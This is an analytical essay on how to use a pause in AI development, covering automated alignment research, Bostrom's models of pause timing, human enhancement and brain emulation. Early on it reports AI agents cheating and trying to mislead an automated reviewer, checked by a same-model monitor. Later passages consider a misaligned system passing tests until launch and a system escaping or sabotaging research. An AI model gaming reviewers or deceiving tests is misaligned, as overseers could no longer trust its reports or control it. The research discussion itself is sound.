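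Carlsmith replies that frontier models' training data already covers these subjects. He thinks the first AI systems able to do the research may not be schemers, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble current models. Developers could also use systems without long-term goals, or learn to detect and prevent scheming. As a last resort, they could use a possible schemer's work if they could check it thoroughly. Carlsmith considers this very dangerous and would first look for alternatives, including restraint.

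Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plans. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the monitor that looked for cheating was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it could share their blind spots, and it relied partly on reading their reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

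Running many copies of an AI system together may create problems that tests of a single copy miss. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Anthropic reports that teams of agents found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of individual agents.

There is much more reason to distrust automated conceptual research than the work Chen and colleagues automated, where a hidden test can expose a bad method. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* also distinguishes between work that is safe to automate and work that people can be confident is safe to automate. It predicts that the amount of work in the second group will depend on how much alignment research people have already done. Automation therefore makes early human research more valuable, because it determines how much AI labour people can use.

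### Leaving enough computing power for safety research

Automated alignment research runs on the same chips that a pause would restrict. Carlsmith says that restraint meant to support this research has to leave enough computing power to run it and give safety researchers access to sufficiently capable models.

The small models in the experiment by Chen and colleagues would fit under almost any cap, because each training run took half an hour on one chip. The agents ran on a frontier model, which needs far more computing power when many copies work at once. A limit on the size of training runs would not affect the agents, but a limit on the total number of chips, or an order to close large data centres, might stop them.

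An exemption for safety research would be easy to abuse, since a company could set the same agents to work on a capabilities benchmark. Carlsmith mentions proposals for chips that measure how much they are used to run models, connect only to approved machines, or certify what training took place. The measurements would show inspectors how much computing power a project used, but not whether the research was about safety.

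A tight cap can still be worthwhile if it makes the delay long enough. With an exponent of 0.4, cutting the number of AI researchers to a tenth cuts yearly progress to about 40% of its previous level, so the delay has to be two and a half times as long to produce the same research. A cap would therefore have to extend a two-year delay beyond about five years to increase the total amount of research.

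The share of computing power that goes to safety matters as well. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* points out that companies assign most of their human researchers to capabilities and will probably do the same with AI systems. Suppose safety research gets 5% of computing power. If a pause cut the total by 80% but safety research got half of what was left, it would have twice as much as before.

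Without such a rule, automation may widen the gap between capabilities and safety. Zvi reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic warned in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suspects that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate, because developers can recover from a failure and try again. If so, no amount of work on automated alignment would close the gap, and the commenter concludes that laws or social norms have to slow capabilities research.

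## Time bought early and time bought near human-level AI

A law that slowed capabilities research would also limit what alignment researchers have to study. They could still study the models that existed when the law took effect, but the systems that worry people most would remain hypothetical. The value of a delay therefore depends partly on when it comes.

### Alignment research while capabilities stand still

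In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. Nobody gets a complex system right on the first attempt, so engineers build one, observe its faults, fix them and test it again. A pause would break this feedback loop by confining researchers to existing models. The best of these was then OpenAI's GPT-4, and Belrose found it hard to imagine how it could be much better aligned. Belrose did not count jailbreaks as evidence against its alignment, because someone who falls for a trick may still be trying to help.

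Belrose's historical evidence comes from the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose calls this period the last "pause" and thinks it produced very little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of the theoretical work, has since said that its efforts failed. Belrose expected a new pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because researchers could not test them by experiment. Governments might also require approval for safety experiments that could improve capabilities, which would slow the research further.

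One forum commenter claimed that no safety group's theory had predicted hallucination, which became a major problem in language models. Anthropic has argued that some dangers appear only in powerful models, that some safety methods work only on large ones, and that researchers need to see how both change as models grow. Critics reply that Anthropic makes money from building such models.

The history is weaker evidence than it seems, because very few people worked on alignment before 2020. The shortage of researchers may explain the poor results just as well as the shortage of capable models. In a pause that began in late 2026, researchers would also have GPT-6.2 Astra and its rivals to work with, which are far more capable than any model available in 2019 or when Belrose was writing.

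One reply to Belrose is that researchers have barely explored theory. Agent foundations still accounts for only about 1% of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences. Another is that nobody understands the existing models well. A commenter complained in 2023 that interpretability researchers were still struggling with models no larger than GPT-2, which was already two generations old. Belrose is optimistic about alignment partly because researchers can read and change every number inside an AI system, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But that access also means researchers would have a lot to investigate during a pause.

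Later events have also weakened the claim that current models are already well aligned. Zvi's complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra concerns an alignment fault, and well-publicised alignment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic led to new calls for a pause in 2026.

The feedback argument shows that safety researchers need access to the best existing models. It justifies companies building better ones only if what researchers learn from a stronger model lowers later risks by more than the model itself adds. Belrose thinks it usually would, provided progress is gradual, because each system would be only slightly more capable than the last and developers could use well-tested systems to help align new ones.

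One critic wanted AI progress to stop at each level until experts broadly agreed that they understood the most powerful current systems. The critic was responding to people who compare aligning human-level AI today to making jet airliners safe in the age of the turboprop. The critic argued that current AI systems, the turboprops in this comparison, aren't safe yet either. Engineers have a collection of tricks that mostly prevent failures, but no theory that explains the failures that still occur. The critic's proposal is close to Carlsmith's greenlighting, and it would eventually give researchers the stronger models Belrose wants.

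### Lifting a pause that isn't working

If alignment research turns out to need stronger models, governments can lift the pause and let companies build them. The main drawback of finding out this way is the time spent waiting. Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence is 50%, and a two-year pause would cut that risk by 10% a year if research can advance without stronger models, and not at all if it can't. In the simplified version of Bostrom's constant-rate model, the pause raises a living person's chance of reaching and surviving the launch if there is at least an 8% chance that research can advance without stronger models. That threshold assumes Carlsmith's death rate of 0.75% a year. With Bostrom's rate of 2.5%, it rises to 27%.

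Someone can therefore think Belrose is probably right and still support a trial. But the calculation assumes that governments would notice the lack of progress and end the pause promptly. Belrose expects the decision to become a culture war almost unrelated to the state of the research. Rival countries that kept developing AI would add pressure to end the pause even if the research was going well.

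### Why later time may be worth more

Grace lists objections she had heard to slowing AI. One is that safety work is probably best done just before someone builds a dangerous system, so the best strategy might be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the work. Someone can accept this claim about timing without thinking that early research is useless.

Before human-level AI exists, researchers must guess how it will work. They can study weaker systems, develop theory and look for methods that seem likely to scale, but Bostrom points out that they can't test those methods on algorithms that nobody has invented. Once developers have a human-level system, researchers can run it in a confined setting, look for ways it fails, raise its capabilities slowly and change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The system can also do some of the research. If the experiments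 with AI systems as researchers are a guide, it would help most with failures that people already know how to measure.

People also tend to take a danger more seriously as it approaches, so alignment research would probably have more money and more researchers during a year of delay near human-level AI than during a year of delay now.

A commenter in a 2023 forum discussion expressed this as an exchange rate. If faster progress costs a year now but gives back half a year later, the trade breaks even when later years are twice as valuable. More generally, giving up *a* early years to gain *b* later ones is worthwhile when

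*b* × *v* > *a*

where *v* is the value of a later year relative to an early one. The commenter thought most safety work so far had been at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe, although the average difference might be smaller.

Faster early progress can leave more time later because it uses up the easy improvements sooner. The commenter imagined that someone had built GPT-3 in 2010 instead of 2020. AI might then have reached its 2023 level by 2018 and progressed more slowly after that, because developers were already making very large training runs. The world would have lost ten years before GPT-3 but had eight years instead of three to study the systems between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That trades ten early years for five later ones, the same rate as in the simple example.

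The commenter thought faster progress had probably become harmful around the time of GPT-3, presumably because the later years had begun, so they didn't conclude that companies should speed up.

### Bostrom's multiphase model

Bostrom's constant-rate model assumes that every year of safety work is equally productive. His multiphase model drops this assumption. Phase 1 lasts until developers could first deploy human-level AI. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and large-scale deployment, which he treats as the launch. He thinks technical difficulty and competition largely determine the length of Phase 1, but company leaders or policymakers may be able to choose the length of Phase 2.

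He divides Phase 2 into four parts. In 2a, researchers make very fast progress because they have the real system. In 2b, they have solved the easiest problems but still progress quickly with help from AI. In 2c, progress has slowed to about the Phase 1 rate, and in 2d only slow, fundamental research remains. The risk at launch is the initial risk multiplied by (1 − *g*)^*t* for each part, where *g* is the fraction by which risk falls each year and *t* is the part's length in years.

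| Part of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Share of risk left at the end | Risk below which it is best to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 70% | about 3% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 52% | about 10% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 40% or 31% | about 31% or 20% |
| 2d | no limit | 2% | keeps falling slowly | over 40% |

The lengths and rates are Bostrom's assumptions, and the last column follows from his results. If human-level AI were available today with a launch risk of 50%, the risk would fall to 35% by the end of 2a, 26% by the end of 2b and 20% by the end of a slow 2c. The best choice is to launch at the end of 2b, after 1.3 years. A risk of 26% is well above the 10% threshold for 2b, but when 2b ends, progress slows and the threshold rises to 31%, so waiting longer is no longer worthwhile.

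Bostrom sets out the other assumptions in an appendix. The death rates are the same as in the constant-rate model. People also discount the future by 3% a year, and a year of life after launch is twice as good as one before. If the launch comes after *T* years and fails, the average person has had

*x* = (1 − e^(−0.055*T*)) / 0.055

discounted years of life, where 0.055 is the 2.5% death rate before launch plus the 3% discount rate. If it succeeds, they also get 65 × e^(−0.055*T*). Bostrom then values a total of *x* years at *x*^0.74/0.74, so twice as many years are worth about 1.67 times as much. The best pause is the one with the highest expected value.

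Bostrom calculates it for eight scenarios and seven levels of initial risk. These are some of his results when risk falls by 5% a year in both Phase 1 and 2c:

| Years until human-level AI | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
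| 20 | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The initial risk is the risk of launching today, so a long Phase 1 lowers it before the pause begins, and a shorter pause is then enough.

The same few numbers recur because most of the pauses end when 2a, 2b or 2c does. Of the 56 combinations, 12 have no pause, and in 32 of the other 44 the pause ends at one of these boundaries. The precise figures therefore depend largely on the lengths Bostrom chose for 2a, 2b and 2c. If he had assumed that 2b lasts three years, many of the 1.3-year pauses would have been longer.

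The fast progress in 2a and 2b also shortens the optimal pause. If human-level AI arrived today with a launch risk of 50%, and the risk fell by a steady 5% a year with no initial burst, the optimal wait under the other assumptions would be about nine years instead of 1.3. A long pause at the threshold makes most sense to someone who doubts that researchers will learn much quickly from the real system.

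These pauses are also short because the calculation counts only people alive today. Someone who counts future generations, and puts the background risk to civilisation at 0.1% a year, would keep waiting through 2d. The simplified rule would then give a pause of nearly 80 years for a launch risk of 50%.

### Hurrying to the threshold

Under Bostrom's assumptions, the first 1.3 years of Phase 2 reduce risk as much as almost 13 years of Phase 1 if risk falls by 5% a year during Phase 1, or about six years if it falls by 10% a year. A year in Phase 2c reduces risk no more than a year in Phase 1, and a year in Phase 2d reduces it less than half as much, so in this model late time is especially valuable only for a little over a year.

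When Bostrom also lets people choose how quickly to reach human-level AI, they often do best by hurrying there and then pausing before launch, a strategy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With an initial risk of 50% and human-level AI five years away at the normal pace, waiting those five years and then pausing for 1.3 would bring the risk at launch down to 20%. In Bostrom's calculation, people do better to reach human-level AI at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. This adds six percentage points of extinction risk but brings the launch forward by five years. At an initial risk of 80%, waiting the five years is better.

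This result holds only if researchers who skip Phase 1 make as much progress in 2a and 2b as those who had five years to prepare, which seems doubtful. Researchers need tools, tests and a good idea of what to look for before they can make use of a new system. Earlier human research may also determine how much of an AI system's alignment work people can trust.

With Bostrom's death rate, hurrying gives a living person about a 72% chance of reaching and surviving the launch, compared with 68% at the normal pace. But if unprepared researchers could cut the risk by only a quarter during the pause, instead of almost half, hurrying would reduce the chance to about 61%. The case for speeding up towards human-level AI therefore depends on how much unprepared researchers could cut the risk during the pause. Bostrom assumes a figure for this, but nobody has measured it.

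### Testing during a late pause

Researchers can use a late pause to find out how dangerous a system is as well as to make it safer. In another version of the model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows the risk when human-level AI arrives. It is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another 20%, and a system with a risk of *r* fails the test with probability *r*.

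By the time of the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50% to 40%. Under Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. A single test does little to distinguish a true risk of 10% from one of 20%, but repeated tests can identify the very dangerous systems. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

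In Bostrom's version, safety progress triggers the tests, so a pause without progress would include no tests. But researchers can test a system that they don't know how to improve. With the same seven possibilities and no safety progress, half of the systems would pass one test, and those would have an average risk of about 20%. If people launched only those, the risk per launch would fall from 50% to about 20%, even though no system had become safer. The other half would have an average risk of 80%, and people would have to keep refusing to launch them.

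A late pause could help in this way even without progress in making systems safer, but this depends on good tests and, as Bostrom acknowledges, on people who will act on a failure. A misaligned system that recognised the test could also behave well until launch, which would make a pass much weaker evidence of safety.

### How much late time could people get?

Greenblatt's plans differ in how much time is available for safety work and who secures it. In Plan A, international cooperation provides about ten years for safety research and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems, perhaps with improvised safeguards. In Plan D, a small team inside a company, with little support and limited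 computing power, tries to get useful research out of AI systems before a handover that is at least plausibly safe.

Combining these times with Bostrom's rates gives a rough idea of what each would buy if all of it came just after human-level AI:

| Plan | Time available | Fall in risk at Bostrom's rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 62% |
| B | 1 to 3 years | 43% to 52% |
| C | 2 to 9 months | 18% to 39% |

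At these rates, the first nine months achieve more than the following nine years. This supports Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on Plans C and D, since even a few months of lead would help a lot. But the time in Plan A wouldn't all come at the end. The table also can't account for the whole gap between Greenblatt's risk estimates for Plans A and E, since Plan A involves much more effort as well as more time.

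If a cautious company slows down now and its rivals catch up, it will have no lead left to use when human-level AI arrives. Rules that take effect near that point don't cause this problem. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company pausing on its own, but he says it is unclear who is ahead now and that any lead is a few months.

If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, neither could safely pause alone. Bostrom suggests that both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, possibly with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

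### The case for stopping earlier

Race pressure may be greatest just when a pause would be most useful. A system close to human level would be extremely valuable to the company or country that had it, and a rival might be only weeks behind. One forum commenter predicted that people will agree more easily not to build human-level AI while it is still far off, because a distant benefit is easier to give up. But clear signs of danger may appear only when AI is close to human level.

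In Bostrom's model, a late pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk by 48%. An early pause of the same length, in Phase 1, cuts it by about 6.5% if progress is 5% a year. If people can have only one of them, aiming for the late pause is better as long as it is at least about a seventh as likely to happen as the early one. If early progress is 10% a year, that threshold rises to about a quarter.

The world may also become more dangerous near the threshold. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of human level could lead to new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones, political instability and a major war. New medicines would take longer to arrive because they need clinical trials, so he expects any sudden change in death rates at that point to be an increase. He therefore recalculates the pauses with a death rate that doubles when Phase 2 begins. If human-level AI is available today and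 the initial risk is 80%, the best pause falls from 6.3 years to 2.6. At an initial risk of 50% it stays at 1.3 years, because the fast progress in 2b is still worth waiting for. Greater danger near the threshold makes long late pauses less attractive, but the danger would have to be much greater to rule out a short one.

Nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, so anyone who plans to stop at the last moment could easily stop too late. If the length of task that AI systems can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year. If a government needed a year to agree on a pause, AI systems would by then be much more capable than the ones that had alarmed it.

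As an invented example, suppose that stopping a year earlier makes people five percentage points less likely to miss the threshold, and that missing it brings a 50% chance of catastrophe. Stopping earlier then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points. That is clearly worth an extra year of waiting if 0.75% of people die each year, but at Bostrom's rate of 2.5%, the lower risk is roughly cancelled by the deaths during that year.

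Bostrom's model also assumes that a human-level system does no harm until someone deploys it, so researchers can safely study it for years in Phase 2. He acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch. If a system could escape or sabotage the research while people studied it, the pause would have to begin before anyone built it, and researchers would get little or none of the fast progress in Phase 2a. The value of time bought near human-level AI therefore depends on whether developers can contain a system they don't yet know how to align.

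Some research takes longer than any late pause is likely to last. If Soares is right that parts of alignment need decades of serial work, a 1.3-year pause can help only with work that is almost finished. To finish by the end of such a pause, a ten-year project would have to start nearly nine years before the pause began. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly argues that building a robust AI safety community in China will probably take a long time. Putting off all such work has drawbacks. Detailed plans for using existing methods, by contrast, are most valuable if human-level AI comes soon.

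### Pausing too early

First on Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong is that it comes too early, so people conclude it was pointless and are less willing to pause later, when it would help. He also worries that if people ignore warnings and no catastrophe follows, later warnings could be discredited. He allows that a failed campaign for a pause might still do some good, for example by persuading governments to fund safety research as a milder alternative.

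An early pause can bring no net benefit if it makes a later pause less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a 1.3-year pause at human-level AI, which would cut the risk by 48%. On average, that lowers the risk by 24%. A two-year pause now that cut the risk by 5% a year would lower it by almost 10%. But if it also reduced the chance of the later pause from 50% to 30%, the two together would lower the risk by only 23% on average, slightly less than with no early pause.

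If the early pause left the chance of a later one unchanged, the total reduction would be 31%. If governments used the early pause to set up inspections that made a later one more likely, the reduction would be larger. An early pause therefore needs to produce results that the public and governments can recognise as useful, but progress in alignment theory may be hard for them to see.

A slowdown avoids some of the problem of choosing when to stop AI development. One 2026 proposal would spread about as much AI progress as was made in 2025 over five to ten years. The last stage before human-level AI would then be slow wherever that threshold was, and researchers would still get somewhat stronger models to study. A critic replied that choosing the right speed would be as hard for governments as choosing the right moment, and that a complete stop is easier to define and enforce.

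## Using the time to make people better at the problem

Every plan so far for using a delay assumes that researchers could solve alignment given enough time, better AI systems to study, or AI systems to help them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt this, so they want a global halt to last until people more intelligent than today's researchers can take over the work.

### Could today's researchers solve alignment?

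In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that alignment looks solvable in principle but that humans are "nowhere close" to solving it. They also think a researcher's belief that they have a solution is poor evidence that they do. Alchemists, for example, wrongly believed they knew how to turn lead into gold. Their mistake did little harm, but Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that failing on the first really dangerous attempt at alignment would be fatal.

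Yudkowsky and Soares think that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might do better. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence. Enhanced researchers might notice when they were rationalising, and might come to expect a plan to work only when it would. That is a lot to expect from intelligence alone, since Einstein also spent decades on a unified theory of physics that failed.

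It is hard to show that the problem is beyond present researchers. The lack of results so far is weak evidence, because so few people have tried. The argument about the first dangerous attempt is also much weaker if researchers can practise on less capable systems that resemble the dangerous ones, as Carlsmith hopes. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but disputes Yudkowsky's case for putting the chance above 98%. The automated research by Chen and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because the agents succeeded on failures that already had benchmarks, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a problem that has no reliable test.

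Another argument for enhancement applies even if today's researchers are capable of solving alignment. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't lower the risk of extinction, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk. The first step is doubtful, because a less intelligent humanity might take much longer to build superintelligence. More intelligent people might also build it sooner, which is one reason to halt AI development first, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

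### A delay that pays off at the end

On this plan, alignment research could make no progress for 20 years without the pause being wasted, because biologists would be doing the important work of making future researchers more capable. Most of the pause's value would still depend on those researchers solving alignment. If they also failed, superintelligence would be about as dangerous at the end of the pause as at the beginning.

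Suppose, with invented figures, that the project takes 30 years and lowers the risk at launch to 20% if it works, but changes nothing if it fails. If *p* is the risk today and *m* the yearly background risk, waiting is better than launching now when the project's chance of success is above

(1 − *p*) × (e^(30*m*) − 1) / (*p* − 0.2)

This leaves out the value of the years people live before the launch.

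| Who counts, and yearly background risk | Chance of success needed if today's risk is 95% | If today's risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Future generations, 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| People alive today, 0.75% | 1.7% | 42% |
| People alive today, 2.5% | 7.4% | not worthwhile even if success is certain |

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares therefore needs very little confidence in enhancement to prefer it to launching now. But the table doesn't compare enhancement with other ways of using the 30 years.

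Yudkowsky and Soares also expect human enhancement to have some benefits that don't require a solution to alignment. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they suggest that more intelligent people could design better treaties, laws and professional norms. Medicine might also advance faster, which would give people less reason to rush towards superintelligence. These benefits would mostly make it easier to keep waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement the most promising of several options, but say it is very uncertain whether it would work.

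### The biological route

Biological enhancement has three stages. Scientists have to develop a method, people with the enhancement have to exist, and those people have to do the research. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. AI systems could speed up the first stage, but the last would still rely on a small number of people thinking at human speed.

Embryo selection is the method closest to use. Fertility clinics create several embryos, a company scores each one by adding up thousands of small genetic effects, and the parents choose which to implant. Nucleus Genomics, an American startup, launched a new scoring model in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports the company's claim that the best of ten embryos will have an IQ about 7 points higher than an average one, and the best of five about 5 points higher. A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* estimated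 gains of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

The expected gain is roughly

*i* × *r* × *σ*

Here *i* is how far the best embryo's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. In the same formula, *r* is the correlation between score and intelligence among siblings, and *σ* is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings, about 10.6 points. Nucleus claims that its score accounts for 19% of the variance between siblings, so *r* is √0.19, or 0.44. Ten embryos then give a gain of 7.1 points, which matches the company's figure. A hundred embryos would give under 12 points, and a thousand would give 15.

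One round of selection is therefore unlikely to produce anyone far beyond Einstein, but it could produce more people of exceptional ability. Among 100,000 children born to average couples who chose the best of ten embryos, about 14 would have an IQ above 160, compared with about 3 without selection. This assumes that the company's claims are right and that IQ follows a normal curve even at the extremes.

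There are good reasons to doubt the claims. The "IQ" in the company's data is a score on a verbal and numerical reasoning test, and the siblings in its validation study were all of European ancestry. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* warns that embryo scores partly reflect social circumstances and work poorly for groups missing from the data. Comparing siblings removes much of the first problem but not the second. An American advertising watchdog told Nucleus to stop implying that it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ, though this was a week before the new model came out. The company said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use this kind of screening. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided.

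The bigger difficulty for a pause is that children take a long time to grow up. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts the number of screened children worldwide in the hundreds as of 2025, and the oldest at just over five. A child born in 2028 would be 25 in 2053, so "more than a decade" considerably understates the wait for any method that starts with embryos.

Larger gains would need methods that don't exist yet. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would make eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryos and repeat the selection several times before any child was born. Five rounds might add around 35 points if each added 7, although the gains would probably shrink. The method requires lab-grown eggs, which companies such as Conception are still trying to produce. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares's reading list includes some speculation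 about connecting brains to computers and a 2023 analysis that argues for editing genes in adult brains. They have spoken to biotechnology researchers who see promising near-term approaches, but they say they aren't experts themselves.

### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would run a detailed computational copy of a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from simulation, which only has to produce similar outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation reproduces the processes inside the brain, so it should remember what the person remembers and reason as they do.

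If it worked, emulation would avoid the slowest parts of the biological route. Carlsmith points out that people could copy emulated researchers and run them faster than biological brains, as they can with AI systems.

Scientists would have to record how neurons behave in a living brain, map the connections between them, and build a model that reproduces both. Mapping has advanced the most. This means cutting a dead brain into very thin slices, photographing them under a microscope, and tracing every neuron from one slice to the next. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But Schons, the project lead for the 2025 report, calculates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that it would have to fall to about one cent to map a human brain for a billion dollars.

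Recording neural activity is further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has yet captured every spike from at least 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings of a worm with about 300 neurons cover half of them for a few minutes. Without such data, researchers have to guess how strongly each neuron affects the others.

Schons gives these rough estimates, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeds:

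| Brain | Neurons | What exists now | First convincing emulation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval fish | about 100,000 | complete fly maps, models of a few behaviours | in 3 to 8 years | about $100 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | models of small regions | 2030s, perhaps 10 years later | about $1 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | crude simulation with guessed wiring | late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later | tens of billions of dollars |

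The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. Even these forecasts may be optimistic. In 2011, a researcher trying to simulate a nematode worm wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem was still open in 2020. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* reports that it was still open in 2025.

A startup called Eon Systems is far more confident. In March 2026 it released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating under the control of what it called an emulated brain, and it plans to emulate a mouse within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the published code came from a 2024 academic model, and that Eon hadn't released the new part, which connects the brain to a body. The 2024 model takes the pattern of connections and the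 number of contacts from a real fly. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains that the rest is predicted or assumed, including the same firing threshold for every neuron. Experimenters tested the model's predictions on living flies and found that some were right and some were wrong.

To do much alignment research, an emulation would also have to learn, and remember what it learned for more than a few minutes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, points out that most existing models keep the connections between neurons fixed, so they can't form new memories. The rules for how these connections change over hours and days are the least understood part of the problem, because the methods that show individual connections destroy the tissue.

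The first human emulations would probably also be scarce. The memo, whose author used an AI system for many of the estimates, estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 leading AI chips to run at normal speed. At 20,000 chips each, 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations. A strict limit on compute might prevent even that, so Carlsmith says a restraint regime would have to make room for emulations.

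More people and money could shorten these timelines. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and fewer than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Carlsmith thinks a massive increase could make a major difference, and that AI systems could speed the work up further. But Schons expects the laboratory work to limit what AI can contribute, because tissue takes time to prepare however fast AI analyses the images. Schons estimates that even a superintelligence would need at least six months, and more realistically over a year.

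### Enhanced people might seek power too

Carlsmith's second objection is that enhanced people might seek power for some of the same reasons as misaligned AI. Even small differences in values could matter a great deal if one person became far more capable than everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans come "pre-aligned". Modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI system may have motives that nobody understands. They accept that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and place them in well-designed institutions.

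This reply works better for biological enhancement than for emulation. A few hundred unusually intelligent people would still need sleep, food and other people's cooperation, and the rest of society would have years to get to know them. An emulation that can run fast and copy itself would have many of the advantages that make AI systems hard to control. It might not share the original person's character either. The memo compares getting an emulation's learning rules slightly wrong to long-term drug use, which can leave someone recognisable but change their emotions and personality. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so scientists couldn't copy a researcher they already trusted.

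### Whether the faster route is better

Carlsmith thinks safe automated alignment researchers will probably arrive sooner than enhanced humans or emulations, and that the chance of making them safe and effective is good enough to justify focusing on them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that arriving sooner doesn't help if the approach fails. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that people couldn't check whether its solution was safe.

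How much speed matters depends on how long restraint can last. Suppose a three-year pause has a 50% chance of holding and a 30-year pause has a 10% chance. If automated research needs three years to solve alignment and enhanced people need 30, enhancement has to be at least five times as likely to work to be as good a choice. If automated research has a 40% chance of success, it is the better choice even if enhancement is certain to work. If it has a 1% chance, enhancement needs only a 5% chance to be as good. The two sides could therefore agree about how long each route would take and still choose differently because they disagree about the odds of success.

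If scientists try to enhance people and nothing happens, the failure is obvious and gives nobody a new reason to launch superintelligence. But people may believe a flawed alignment solution produced by AI systems, and launch because of it. A fair comparison would count this as an extra risk of relying on AI, the faster route, though enhanced researchers could also produce a flawed solution that people believe if they were less reliable than Yudkowsky and Soares hope.

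Governments could begin both biological enhancement and automated alignment research in the first year of a pause, because enhancement uses different scientists and far less computing power. Carlsmith expects that enhanced researchers would eventually have to study real AI systems, and would then need the same tests and approval procedures as anyone else. Existing researchers could begin developing those tests and procedures during the decades before the enhanced researchers grow up.

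## What governments and other institutions can learn and build during a delay

Governments can start building tests and approval procedures without enhanced researchers or any progress in alignment. The work starts when an AI system shows a new ability or causes an accident, and officials decide that it matters. Legislators then write rules, an agency hires people who can test AI systems, and inspectors begin to enforce the rules. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and power companies strengthen their own defences.

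### How long the steps take

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, has been through most of these steps. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The later dates come from the law firm CMS and from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026):

| Step | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
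| Bans on some uses apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products apply | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

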